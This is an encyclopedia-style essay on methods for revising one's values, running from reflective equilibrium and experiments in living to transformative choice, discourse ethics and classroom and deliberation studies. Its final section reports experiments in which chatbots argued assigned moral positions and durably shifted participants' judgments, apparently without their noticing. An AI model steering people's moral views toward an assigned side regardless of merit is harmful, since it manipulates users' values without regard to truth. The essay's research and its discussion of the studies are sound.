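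With the original scoring rule, 62% of Freivogel and Cacean's setups had more than one optimum. Freivogel's earlier paper looked only at the best results, which are global optima where the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. Of the 13,621 setups that led to such a result, 77% led to exactly one. In the others, the same initial commitments and weights could lead to different equilibria, depending on how the agent broke ties. If reflective equilibrium alone determined her values, they would not be fully defined in those cases. Real cases probably involve more ties, because people have far more than seven sentences to consider. Tanja Rechnitzer's attempt to justify a precautionary principle by this method involved more than a hundred elements.

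Freivogel also compared pairs of agents who started with different commitments but faced the same arguments. Where each agent had only one possible result, the two reached the same one in 27% of pairs. Partial agreement increased, however, with commitments that could be combined without contradiction in 7% of the initial pairs and 31% of the resulting pairs. Freivogel then tried all 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments with each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, and together they reached only 22 different positions. Yet for every set of arguments, each sentence appeared in at least one equilibrium and its negation in another.

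Freivogel concludes that the method can justify several conflicting views, but not just any view. This is fair for an individual, whose initial judgments rule out most positions. It is less reassuring for a group, because every sentence is supported by some possible starting point and its negation by another. The agents in these simulations never talk to one another. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model of a whole community and found that its members had surprising difficulty converging on a small number of equilibria.

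### The objection from bad starting points

Richard Brandt, who preferred to test desires by cognitive psychotherapy, objected that nobody had given a reason to think that confidence in a moral judgment makes it credible. If the initial judgments are baseless, fitting them together may only produce a coherent fiction. He also thought the method too conservative. Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on how much weight an agent gives to faithfulness to her initial judgments, since a low weight lets her move further from them.

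According to Freivogel and Cacean, if faithfulness to an agent's initial judgments has no weight at all, every theory with a single principle is optimal once she accepts all its consequences. She could then adopt any consistent candidate principle, whatever she originally believed. Her initial judgments may be poor evidence, but they are needed to connect the result to her.

Peter Singer objects to relying on some particular judgments because of where they come from. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it. Joshua Greene and colleagues found in 2001 that thinking about cases like pushing produces more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. Singer argues that our ancestors could kill at close quarters throughout our evolution, whereas diverting a trolley has been possible only for a century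 or two. He sees no moral significance in this difference and concludes that such judgments should not have a central role in moral theory.

Folke Tersman answers that the wide method can include Singer's argument as a background theory. Someone convinced by it might give up sentence 3 and keep sentence 2, a result that neither set of weights in the example gave. This seems a good answer to Singer, although it helps only someone who is convinced by his argument. If she is more confident that pushing is wrong than that the origin of her judgment discredits it, she can reject the argument and still be in equilibrium.

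Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued the point with the extreme case of a man who judges, calmly and with complete confidence, that killing people at random is morally required. His judgment meets Rawls's conditions, and he may be able to build a coherent view around it. Defenders of the method are reluctant to exclude the judgment beforehand, because that would require standards for what is unreasonable, which they want people to work out through reflection.

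The Stanford Encyclopedia entry compares the random killer to a scientist so committed to creationism that his findings are unreasonable even though he has apparently followed scientific procedure. The comparison is imperfect because other scientists can confront the creationist with fossils and experiments, while the killer's critics have only arguments, which fail unless he finds them persuasive.

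T. M. Scanlon has a better reply. He says we can accept that someone has searched conscientiously for reflective equilibrium without accepting that his conclusions are justified. We can ask where his reasoning diverged from ours, and whether he or we made the better decision at that point, so we needn't endorse the killer's view. But if the killer can be in equilibrium and still be unjustified, justification takes more than equilibrium. Baumberger and Brun accept in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding* that a coherent position is not enough. Catherine Elgin similarly holds that coherence counts only if it rests on commitments that were tenable to begin with, though Brandt would still ask what made them tenable.

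This is a serious problem for moral realists, because they need some reason to think that our initial judgments are connected to the moral truth. It is less serious for someone who only wants to know what she cares about, because her judgments are some evidence of that simply by being hers. Rawls himself described the method as "a kind of psychology". On this reading, the random killer may have correctly discovered what he values, though everyone else still has good reason to stop him. But part of Brandt's objection remains. When the girl's mother feels sure that treatment must continue, she may be expressing exhaustion or her doctor's hopes rather than her own values, even if her judgments fit together perfectly.

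Critics also complain that the wide method has become almost empty, because its defenders respond to every objection by adding it to the things to be considered. Scanlon largely agrees, but replies that the method still rules out treating any class of judgments as justified in advance, or excluding any class of considered judgments from the start. The mother may therefore question anything, including the method's own rules, but she gets little guidance on what to question first. The formal model gives much more definite instructions, but only because its list of sentences is fixed from the beginning. She may never have been in a position to form the judgment that would settle her case, and rearranging her existing judgments will not supply it.

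## Learning what to value through experience

Alan refuses refried beans because they look like sewage. To find out whether he likes them, he has to taste them; rearranging his other opinions about food is not enough. Some philosophers think people can similarly learn what is worth caring about for its own sake by living a certain way and seeing how it goes. Unlike tasting beans, however, some of these experiences change the person who has them, so by the time she can judge the result, she may no longer care about the things that led her to choose the experience.

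### Mill's experiment on himself

Lee (2003), in *Experiments in Living*, quotes John Stuart Mill's argument that the worth of different ways of life "should be proved practically" by anyone who wants to try them. Mill limited this freedom to matters that do not primarily concern other people, and he did not allow anyone to injure others. The sick girl's mother cannot appeal to this freedom, because her daughter would be the one undergoing the experiment.

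Anderson (1991), in *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, treats Mill's life as such an experiment. His father had raised him on the philosophy of Jeremy Bentham, who thought that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ in value only in amount. At twenty, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about. He realized that he would not, and fell into a depression that began to lift when he turned to literature, especially Wordsworth's poems. He came to believe that some pleasures are higher in kind than others. On Anderson's reading, a higher pleasure involves recognizing an excellence, such as beauty or nobility, and a person needs a cultivated imagination to have it. Bentham's theory did not account for such recognition, so Mill could not use it to understand what was wrong with his life.

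The evidence here for or against a conception of the good is whether someone who lives by it can make sense of herself in its terms and get through a crisis with its help. Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, remarks on how first-personal this test is. Mill was both the experimenter and the only subject, and his depression had other possible causes, including an education so severe that he started Greek at three. A follower of Bentham could also reply that Mill had merely underestimated how much pleasure poetry gives.

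Even if Bentham's theory did make Mill miserable, that might show only that it is a bad theory to believe. Philosophers call a theory self-effacing if people do worse by its own standard when they accept it, and such a theory could still be true. Someone looking for a conception of the good to live by can fairly reject one she cannot live by, but a moral realist would want a further argument before concluding that the theory is false.

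### Ends as hypotheses

John Dewey thought people should test their values all the time, not only in a crisis like Mill's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, he distinguished valuing something, which may be mere impulse or habit, from judging whether to value it. A woman who eats ice cream out of habit values it, but she starts to judge whether she should when she discovers that it gives her stomach aches. She imagines what it would be like to give it up, take pills or buy a lactose-free kind. If she concludes that the lactose-free kind is best, she is predicting that she will value the consequences of choosing it. She would be wrong if it tasted bad or had an unforeseen effect that she could not accept.

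Dewey argues that people do not fully know what their end is until they know what it will take to reach it, so this is more than a choice of means to a fixed end, such as eating dessert in comfort. He imagines a walker on her way to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would span it is narrow, she has poor balance, and a hungry-looking bear is on the other side. She decides she would rather not go to the lake. In deciding this, she takes it for granted that she does not want to fall or be eaten. Dewey accepts that a person must hold some values fixed while she deliberates, but she can question those values on another occasion.

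Dewey also holds that people work out how much each value matters as they choose, rather than bringing fixed weights to the choice. Suppose a man who normally cares more about a suit's price and durability than its style needs one for job interviews. He has to decide afresh how much each quality matters, and doing so may lead him to care more about style than he did before. Hermerén and colleagues describe a kind of value uncertainty in which a person knows what she values but not how much. If Dewey is right, she may have no existing weights to discover and may have to settle them as she chooses.

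Dewey's account also supports an objection to full-information theories. Their defenders tend to improve the adviser's knowledge but not her character. Dewey thought that before endorsing a desire, a person should ask whether she could approve of someone who had it. He also denied that information could ever be complete, because circumstances change and people keep imagining new ways to live. In his view, anyone who wants to skip to the end and see what is ultimately valuable wants to skip human life.

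When a trial fails, the person may have chosen the wrong solution or misunderstood the problem, just as a doctor may have to reconsider a diagnosis when the treatment doesn't work. Suppose the mother brings her daughter home and the girl is still unhappy. The mother can't tell from this one failure whether being at home matters less than she thought, or whether the girl was unhappy in the hospital because she missed her friends and still misses them at home.

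Welchman (2010), in *Dewey's moral philosophy*, explains that Dewey thought experience could confirm value judgments even though he did not believe in special moral facts. An anti-realist can therefore use his method. But a judgment is confirmed by the person valuing the result, and acting on the judgment may have changed what she values. The man with the suit might expect to care more about style once he has a better-paid job, and buy the stylish suit now for that reason. Dewey allowed this but did not require it.

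### Pleasure as a kind of observation

Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, tries to say what a person observes when she learns that something is worth wanting. His main example is Michelle, who looks after office plants for a living. She tried to revive a nearly leafless tree only because replacing it would have been expensive. She pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone, and she was thrilled when the leaves came back. She came to want to care for trees, and then, more generally, to do work that brought living things back to health.

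Millgram compares Michelle's pleasure to seeing milk in the refrigerator. Someone who opens the door and sees the carton finds himself believing it is there, without inferring this from his other beliefs, though he could be mistaken. In the same way, Michelle found the work desirable while she was doing it. She then generalized from one tree to other living things, as a scientist might generalize from a sample. Millgram calls this practical induction.

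Displeasure is also evidence about what to value. Pat was waiting tables in New York while trying to become a dancer. She kept losing jobs, could not pay her rent, and noticed that she was crying all the time. On the first day of yet another job, she quit before taking an order. Pat says she was giving up waitressing because she had learned from her misery that it was wrong for her, and was not just trying to stop feeling miserable.

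Donald Hubin would presumably say that Michelle wanted enjoyable work all along and only learned where to find it. Millgram replies that if she had wanted only pleasure, she would not really have cared about the trees. He compares pursuing pleasure for its own sake to seeking out sincere-sounding people in order to acquire more beliefs. Anyone who knew he was listening to them for that reason would soon stop believing them. Pleasure also tends to feel hollow to someone who thinks it is no guide to what is worth having, which is one reason to distrust the pleasures of an experience machine. These arguments make it hard to believe that pleasure was Michelle's only end. They are less effective against the claim that she had always wanted a challenge, though Millgram warns that a critic can explain away any new desire by inventing a vaguer old one behind it.

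On this account, a value is probably mistaken if getting what one wanted turns out to be disappointing. But this evidence is fallible. Millgram mentions that drug addicts' pleasure doesn't show that the drug is good for them, and he suggests that the unpleasantness of altruism may mislead in the opposite way. For example, a mother may be right to stay at the hospital even if she finds every hour there dreadful.

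Millgram argues that pleasure can be evidence even though people enjoy different things, because different things really are desirable for different people. That is reasonable, but it makes errors harder to detect, because a person can explain any odd pleasure as a discovery about what is good for her in particular. Repeated trials help a little. In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram suggests first trying the parts of a large ambition that might disappoint.

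### Making a vague aim definite

Some aims are too vague to test. A person who wants an entertaining evening must first decide what would count as one, and the mother, who wants her daughter to have a good life for as long as it lasts, must decide what a good life would be for a sick three-year-old. Philosophers call this specifying an end. The person is settling what she values, which goes further than drawing finer distinctions among her options while her values stay the same.

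Millgram reports Sarah Broadie's objection that facts and logic are not enough to derive a more definite end from a vaguer one. Adding a premise about what the vaguer end really involves would allow the derivation, but then one has to ask where that premise came from. Aurel Kolnai concluded that the process of making ends more definite was "shot through with arbitrariness".

Henry Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, proposes that a person can specify an end without being arbitrary by choosing the version that best fits all her other ends. Trained perception helps her notice which of those ends are at stake in a situation. The mother might first think that a good life means as much time at home as possible. She might then see that her daughter is frightened at night when no nurse is near, and remember that she also wants her daughter to feel safe. A version that ignored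 this would fit badly with her other ends, which would show her that it was mistaken. Richardson does not offer a formula for fit. Garver, in *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's later book, quotes him as saying that practical reasoning "cannot be usefully formalized as having a 'logic' of its own".

Fit has the same limits here as in reflective equilibrium, since two versions of an end may fit equally well. Millgram's answer to Broadie is that the missing premise can come from experience. He did not know whether a show by the mime troupe Mummenschanz would count as entertainment, and no description helped, but he could find out by going. His answer combines well with Richardson's, because a person can use fit to rule out versions of her end that clash with the rest of what she cares about, and then try one of those that remain.

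### Reaching for a value one does not yet have

Michelle came to care about trees by accident. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Agnes Callard (2018) asks how anyone could set out to acquire a value she lacks, adapting a dilemma from Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from values the person already has, she is only working out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't, she seems to have no reason to pursue it, and the change just happens to her.

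Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, illustrates the difference between self-cultivation and aspiration with two examples from her own life. She gave up vegetarianism because it meant refusing food that her relatives in Hungary had cooked for her, and she already valued being a good guest. She calls this self-cultivation because she knew exactly what she would gain. When she entered graduate school in classics, she could see something good in a classicist's life but could not have said what it was. She read thousands of pages, composed Greek prose and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She calls this aspiration because she was trying to appreciate something she did not yet appreciate.

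An aspirant acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, which she can't fully understand until she becomes the person she is trying to be. A student taking a music class might say that he wants to appreciate music for its own sake, but this sounds unconvincing because he doesn't appreciate it yet. Callard escapes the dilemma by making the later self the standard for the earlier one, so the student's efforts succeed to the extent that they bring him closer to a music lover's understanding. His current partial grasp of music, not his later self, moves him to act. He also needs teachers who already love music, though he relies on them less as he learns.

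*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of Callard's book, objects that her aspirants respect their pursuits intellectually but don't desire them. This description fits the music student better than the young Callard, who felt free and powerful walking around Berkeley with ancient Greece and Rome in her head. Without such moments, an aspirant would have little evidence that she was on the right track. Pat took her misery as a sign that she was in the wrong job, but a bored student of Greek might spend years taking his boredom as a sign of how much he has left to learn.

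Callard doesn't say how he could tell, because she assumes that the changes she discusses are improvements. Her own career in classics was, in her words, "brief and doomed". If an aspirant never comes to see the value she was looking for, it may not have been there, or she may have given up too soon. Her teachers' opinion is some help, but they already love the subject, so they are not neutral judges of its value.

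### Choices that change the chooser

In ordinary decision theory, a person estimates how good each possible outcome would be, multiplies that by its probability and adds up the results. Someone offered a job might think she is equally likely to enjoy it, which she rates at 8, or to find it dull, which she rates at 4. The job's expected utility is then 6. She is uncertain how the job will turn out but knows how much she would value each outcome.

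Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people deciding whether to have a first child do not know what having one will be like, and so do not know how much they will value it. She starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every scientific fact about color but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When Mary leaves and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Beforehand, she could not have known whether she would find it joyful or frightening, so she could not have said how much she would value it.

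Paul thinks that someone without children is in Mary's position. No other human experience is enough like having one's own child to show what it would be like. If the choice depends on what parenthood would be like for her, she cannot give that outcome even an approximate value, so she cannot compare it with staying childless. Choosing to stay childless on this basis is no more rational, because it relies on the same comparison. She might have other reasons, such as wanting to pass on her genes, but the unknown experience could be good or bad enough to outweigh them.

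Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person cannot know what it is like without having it. The experience is personally transformative if it also changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. Seeing red is mainly epistemically transformative for Mary. For most people, having a child is both, and philosophers who use "transformative experience" without qualification mean an experience that is both.

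Paul's argument from ignorance is the easier of the two problems to answer. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) argues that a new experience can resemble familiar ones enough for someone to say how likely she is to find it desirable. A woman who has looked after her sister's baby might think there is a 70% chance that she would rate parenthood at 9 and a 30% chance that she would rate it at 2. Parenthood then has an expected utility of 6.9, which she can compare with that of the alternative. Sharadin (2015) also thinks that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice. Both seem to be right, since people routinely make sensible decisions on evidence no better than this. Her sister's baby may be a poor guide to her own, but she can be less confident and adjust the probabilities accordingly.

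Paul has also suggested that someone might choose to have a child because she wants to discover what new preferences she would have. Callard objects that this reason is too general, since it would support emigrating just as well and so doesn't help her choose between the two.

The change in preferences is harder to deal with. Even if the woman could predict exactly how she would feel, she would still have to decide whether to go by her present preferences or the ones she would have as a parent. Edna Ullmann-Margalit discussed such choices in a 2006 paper on what she called big decisions, which include marrying and leaving one's homeland. As Callard quotes her, such a choice "straddles two discontinuous personalities with two different rationality bases". Ullmann-Margalit concluded that any recommendation would arbitrarily favor one of the two. She thought there was no rational way to make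 these choices, so she did not call people who make them irrational.

*Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, notes that this debate assumes a single decision, after which the change happens by itself. Callard thinks people become parents or citizens of a new country gradually, and learn to value their new lives as they go. This is plausible for emigrants who spend years visiting a country and learning its language. Prospective parents can also do some gradual preparation, but at some point they have to decide whether to have a child.

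### Weighing present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks such choices can be rational. He had spent more than a decade unable to decide whether to adopt a child. He knew he would dislike having less time for his friends, but he had also seen other people's values change when they became parents. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he proposes treating himself as a collective of different selves. Each self rates the options, and he chooses the option with the highest weighted average rating.

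A woman is choosing between parenthood and a research career that would leave no room for children. She now rates research 8 and parenthood 4. If she became a parent, she would come to rate parenthood 10. If she became a researcher, she would come to rate research 7, because some of the excitement would wear off. Let w be the weight on her present self, and 1 − w the weight on whichever later self she becomes.

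| Weight on present self (w) | Research: 8w + 7(1 − w) | Parenthood: 4w + 10(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **8** | 4 |
| 0.5 | **7.5** | 7 |
| 3/7 | 7.43 | 7.43 |
| 0.25 | 7.25 | **8.5** |
| 0 | 7 | **10** |

The score for research simplifies to 7 + w and the score for parenthood to 10 − 6w. Parenthood scores higher only if w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. If she counts both selves equally, she should become a researcher.

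The result is sensitive to the 10, which Paul says she cannot know. If she thinks she is equally likely to rate parenthood 10 or 6, its expected rating from her later self is 8. Parenthood then scores higher only if w is below 1/5.

The ratings also have to be on the same scale, since parents may just be more generous with high numbers. One solution Pettigrew considers is the zero-one rule, which rescales each self's ratings so that her worst option gets 0 and her best gets 1. Suppose that the parent would prefer parenthood and the researcher would prefer research. Each later self then gives her own life 1, while the present self gives research 1 and parenthood 0. If the present self's weight is w, research scores 1 and parenthood scores 1 − w, so research wins whenever the present self has any weight. That seems wrong, because the rule discards the information that she would be much happier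 with her life as a parent.

Another solution is to look for fixed points, things that matter equally to both selves. Two are enough to line up the scales. Pettigrew observed that new parents do not like their friends any less, even though they would rather spend time with their child. So perhaps both selves care equally about an afternoon with friends, and equally little about a dull afternoon alone. If both rate the dull afternoon 0, but the present self gives the afternoon with friends 6 and the parent gives it 7.5, the parent's numbers are a quarter too high. Her 10 is equal to an 8 on the present self's scale, and the threshold is again 1/5. This is a sensible way to compare the two, provided that becoming a parent leaves some of her attitudes unchanged. An experience that changes someone more thoroughly will leave her with fewer fixed points.

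Even with a common scale, she needs a value for w. She might weight each outlook by how long it will last. If her present values would last one more year and her later ones forty, w would be 1/41 and the calculation would strongly favor parenthood. But a bad value does not deserve more weight for being hard to get rid of. Derek Parfit defended caring less about a future self to whom one is less psychologically connected. On that approach, the more parenthood would change her, the less weight her later values would get. This would protect her from changes she now finds alien, but it would also count against changes that would make her wiser.

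Neither rule accounts for whether the later values are better. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension payments to charity, knowing that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. He might trust his present self more if he expects to become selfish, or less if he thinks he does not yet understand what he will owe his family. Either way he is making a judgment about value, and his retired self might judge differently. Pettigrew's formula shows exactly how much depends on this judgment, but Fernando still has to make it.

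A later self's approval can also be misleading. Nudges steer people's choices without forbidding any option, and Pettigrew discusses the worry that someone may approve of a nudge afterward only because it changed her values. Choices that nobody else has influenced can have the same effect. In one of his examples, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove this risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she would not exchange it for any other, and she will be glad she did not wait.

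She should clearly wait, and weighing the preferences of her present and later selves can explain why. Suppose she now rates waiting 9 and conceiving at once 2, and will later rate having had her child 10, whichever child she has. If her present self gets weight w and her later self gets 1 − w, waiting scores 10 − w and conceiving now scores 10 − 8w. Her later rating is the same in both cases, so her present preference decides the matter if she gives it any weight above zero.

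## Changing one's values through dialogue

A person can imagine an informed adviser, balance her judgments against principles or try out a way of life without discussing it with anyone, but then she can weigh only the considerations she happens to think of. The sick girl's mother may never have wondered how her daughter would cope with weeks in an isolation room until a nurse brings it up.

Other people may also notice when the mother is rationalizing. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer note in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* that people often seem to use moral reasoning only afterward, to justify conclusions they would have reached anyway. Professional ethicists get more practice at moral reflection than almost anyone, yet they appear to behave no better than other people of similar social background. If the mother keeps changing her arguments but not her conclusion, her sister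 may notice before she does.

People also need better reasons for a decision when they have to justify it to someone else. The mother can tell herself that another transplant feels right, but if the girl's father disagrees, she has to look for a reason that he could accept too. She may find one that only sounds good, so the benefit depends on how the two of them talk.

### What would make a discussion fair

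The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas made this demand for justification the basis of morality. Immanuel Kant had thought that a person could test a moral rule in her own head, by asking whether she could will that everyone follow it. Habermas (1998), in *Communicative Ethics*, objects that this works only if people are alike enough for each to imagine herself into everyone else's situation. Where their traditions and ways of life differ, they have to test the rule together, each from her own point of view. He lists four conditions that people take for granted whenever they argue seriously:

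1. The discussion excludes nobody who could make a relevant contribution.
2. All participants have an equal opportunity to contribute.
3. They mean what they say.
4. Nobody puts pressure on them, from outside the discussion or within it, so only the better reasons decide whether they say yes or no.

Kesselring (2017) points out that without such conditions, even a consensus may be distorted. A meeting at the hospital could easily break the fourth condition if the mother is afraid of annoying the doctors. The girl is three and cannot argue about her own treatment, so other people must speak for her, and they may disagree about what is good for her.

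Habermas's "discourse principle" holds that a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a discussion of this kind. For moral norms he adds a more specific requirement, that everyone be able to accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects that general observance of the norm would have on each person's interests and values. This approach deals with the random killer better than reflective equilibrium does, because his potential victims could not accept his principle however coherent his views are, but it does not show that he is wrong about what he values.

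Critics say the argument is circular because Habermas can derive equal respect from discussion only by building it into the rules. He replies that the rules apply to arguing and are not yet moral duties. For example, a debater can give an opponent equal time without thinking he owes that opponent anything afterward. This reply seems to answer the objection, but it leaves Habermas with little to say to someone who has no interest in arguing.

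He thinks agreement on a norm in a fair discussion helps to make the norm valid, whereas agreement about a fact is only a sign that it is true. He is not a moral realist, since he denies that norms describe an order independent of us, but he does not think people simply invent them either.

Habermas expects people in modern societies to go on disagreeing about what makes a life good. Discussion can help each of them understand her own conception of the good, but he thinks any attempt to work out a shared one will fail. He treats lasting disagreement about a moral norm as more serious, because a norm is not valid if some people could not accept it even after a fair discussion. The mother's doubt about whether extra months of life are worth having in pain is at least partly about what makes a life good. On that part, Habermas's view gives her no assurance that even a fair discussion would lead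 to agreement.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that hearing opponents is valuable even when it doesn't lead to agreement. An unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain a part of the truth that the common opinion leaves out. Even if it is completely false, people who never hear it defended forget the reasons for their own view and eventually what it means. Mill wanted them to hear it from someone who believes it, since a teacher summarizing an opponent's position seldom presents it at its strongest.

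Mill expected people to settle more and more questions as humanity improved, but he thought something would be lost as they did, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute for real opponents. Until humanity had improved, he thought differences of opinion did more good than harm. He admitted that open debate often makes partisans more extreme, but thought its benefits go mostly to calmer bystanders. The mother has not taken a side, so she might learn more from two doctors who disagree than either doctor learns from the other.

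### Classroom arguments about meat

Both accounts assume that argument can change what people care about. In 2017, Schwitzgebel and colleagues tested this with 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. They chose the ethics of eating meat partly because most philosophers who write about it think that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat, so any effect of the arguments would probably be in that direction.

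One group of students read an article by James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the animals' suffering. The other group read an article by Singer about giving to charity. Each group then had a 50-minute discussion and could watch a video. Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable effect on the students' purchases, while his two co-authors predicted that the students who had read about meat would buy less of it.

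About a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. Campus receipts for 495 students, covering 13,642 purchases, showed that those who had studied meat also bought less of it for at least several weeks. But when students received vouchers for one campus restaurant, only a third used them, and 10% of each group chose a meal without meat or fish.

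In 2019 the researchers repeated the experiment in three other classes (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*). All 730 students read Rachels and discussed his argument, and about half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of these students, whom they compared with 226 students from outside the classes. The table covers purchases of at least $4.99, which are more likely to be meals.

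| Students | Purchases with meat, before | Purchases with meat, after |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, studied charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2017, studied meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2019, outside the classes | 52% | 53% |
| 2019, studied meat without the film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, studied meat with the film | 51% | 37% |

The 2019 decline among students who did not see the film could easily be due to chance, although a fall from 30% to 25% across purchases of every size was narrowly statistically significant. Opinions changed about as much without the film as with it, so the film may have affected what students bought without making them any more convinced that eating meat was wrong. Brandt, who wanted people to picture the facts vividly, might approve of this effect. Habermas would ask whether the film had given the students a reason to change what they bought or had only shocked them.

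Students' opinions were also a poor guide to what they bought. In 2019, 20% of later purchases by students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical contained meat, compared with 26% of purchases by students who did not think so. Habermas himself says that agreement does not lead directly to action. Among the 2017 students with enough receipts to judge, only one seems to have become a vegetarian after the class.

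Some of the influence was probably social. Vegetarians led all the 2017 discussions about meat, and agreement that eating it is unethical ranged from 27% among one teacher's students to 59% among another's. The 2019 students bought less meat even if their teacher was not a vegetarian. But when they could anonymously pledge at the end of class to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, the share who did ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. One teacher reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

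Mill would also have objected that, although the teachers presented arguments on both sides, the students had no assigned reading by anyone who defended eating meat.

In a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues, which Schwitzgebel and colleagues summarize, economics students at Occidental College learned about meat's effects on the climate and health. The share of their purchases containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level over the academic year.

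It is harder to say whether any of these students ended up with better-founded values. They moved toward the view that most specialists hold, which is some evidence of improvement. But the researchers measured what the students thought and bought, not whether the students could answer a good defense of eating meat. The students' values may not have changed at all. Like Betty, who would care about octopuses if she knew more about them, they may have cared about suffering all along and only learned how much factory farming causes.

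Some arguments also fail to persuade. The students who read Singer's article were less likely than the others to say they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. They may have resented the challenge or realized how much they would have to give up.

### A weekend of deliberation

A deliberative poll comes closer to Habermas's conditions. The organizers invite a representative sample of people to discuss public issues with facilitators' help, and ask for their opinions before and after. According to Participedia, "America in One Room" brought together 523 randomly selected registered voters for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss the economy, health care, the environment, immigration and foreign policy.

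Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, compared these voters with a control group who answered the same questions. The participants' views on policy became much less polarized, and so did their feelings about the opposing party. Levine, in *the “America in One Room” experiment*, reports that support typically fell among Republicans for proposals further to the right and among Democrats for proposals further to the left.

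People who give up a favorite proposal after hearing from those it would hurt are doing what Habermas hoped for. But people may also moderate their views to get along with others they have come to like, and being in the middle does not make a position more likely to be right. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, argue that measuring polarization does not show whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. A group could become less divided because its members had reconsidered each issue separately, or because they had all moved toward the center.

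The change in policy views may not have lasted either. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) describes more moderate attitudes in the short run and more civic engagement in the long run. One of its discussion questions presupposes that participants eventually returned to their old views. In any case, a changed opinion about policy need not reflect a changed value. A voter might turn against an immigration proposal only because she has learned that it would not work.

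### Conversations with a chatbot

An experiment with AI chatbots gives clearer evidence that conversation can change moral views themselves. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, used 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In ten of them, the harm leads to a better outcome overall, so someone who follows moral rules and someone who looks only at consequences will disagree. In the other ten it does less good, and both should reject it. Comparing a person's answers to the two sets yields separate scores for her utilitarian inclination (U) and her rule-based inclination (D):

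U = C − I

D = I / (1 − U)

Here C is the share of harmful acts she rejects when they are wrong under both approaches, and I is the share she rejects when the approaches conflict. If she rejects nine out of ten in the first case and four out of ten in the second, U is 0.5 and D is 0.8.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each one with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and judged it again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a version of the chatbot instructed to reason from moral rules or one instructed to reason from overall welfare. Two weeks after the discussions, the participants judged the dilemmas alone again.

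The two groups had similar scores at the start, but each chatbot moved people toward its principles. Immediately after the conversations, the group with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group on rule-based inclination, and the group with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 higher on utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

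In a second experiment, 274 Americans also rated 11 proposed policies. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's rule-based inclination, which made them less willing to vote for any of these policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and the death penalty. The utilitarian chatbot had no comparable effect. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who are anxious not to break a moral rule find it safer to leave existing policies alone.

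The researchers conclude that participants internalized the chatbots' arguments. Participants may partly have been remembering their conclusions, since they were tested two weeks later on the same dilemmas they had discussed. The effect on policy views suggests that more than memory was involved, but it doesn't show that anyone's values became better founded. Participants' views seem to have depended on which chatbot they happened to talk to, much as a cup of coffee, in Dai's example, might affect where someone's reflection ends. A pluralist might say instead that each group had learned part of the truth, but that seems less likely. Mill would have recommended that participants talk to both chatbots.

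A smaller experiment separates persuasion from the merits of a case even more sharply. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter judgment if the person's rating was below five and a more lenient one if it was above five.

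Ratings that began at an average of 3.2 rose to 4.4 after the conversation and stood at 4.7 two weeks later, while those that began at 7.5 fell to 7.1 and then 7.0. Ratings hardly changed when people talked to a neutral chatbot about other things. The persuasive chatbot chose its side based only on the person's first answer, so its success is no evidence that the new ratings were more accurate.

Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the influence, because participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for a conclusion without finding the chatbot especially convincing. Any participants who did notice would still have needed a way to tell insight from manipulation.

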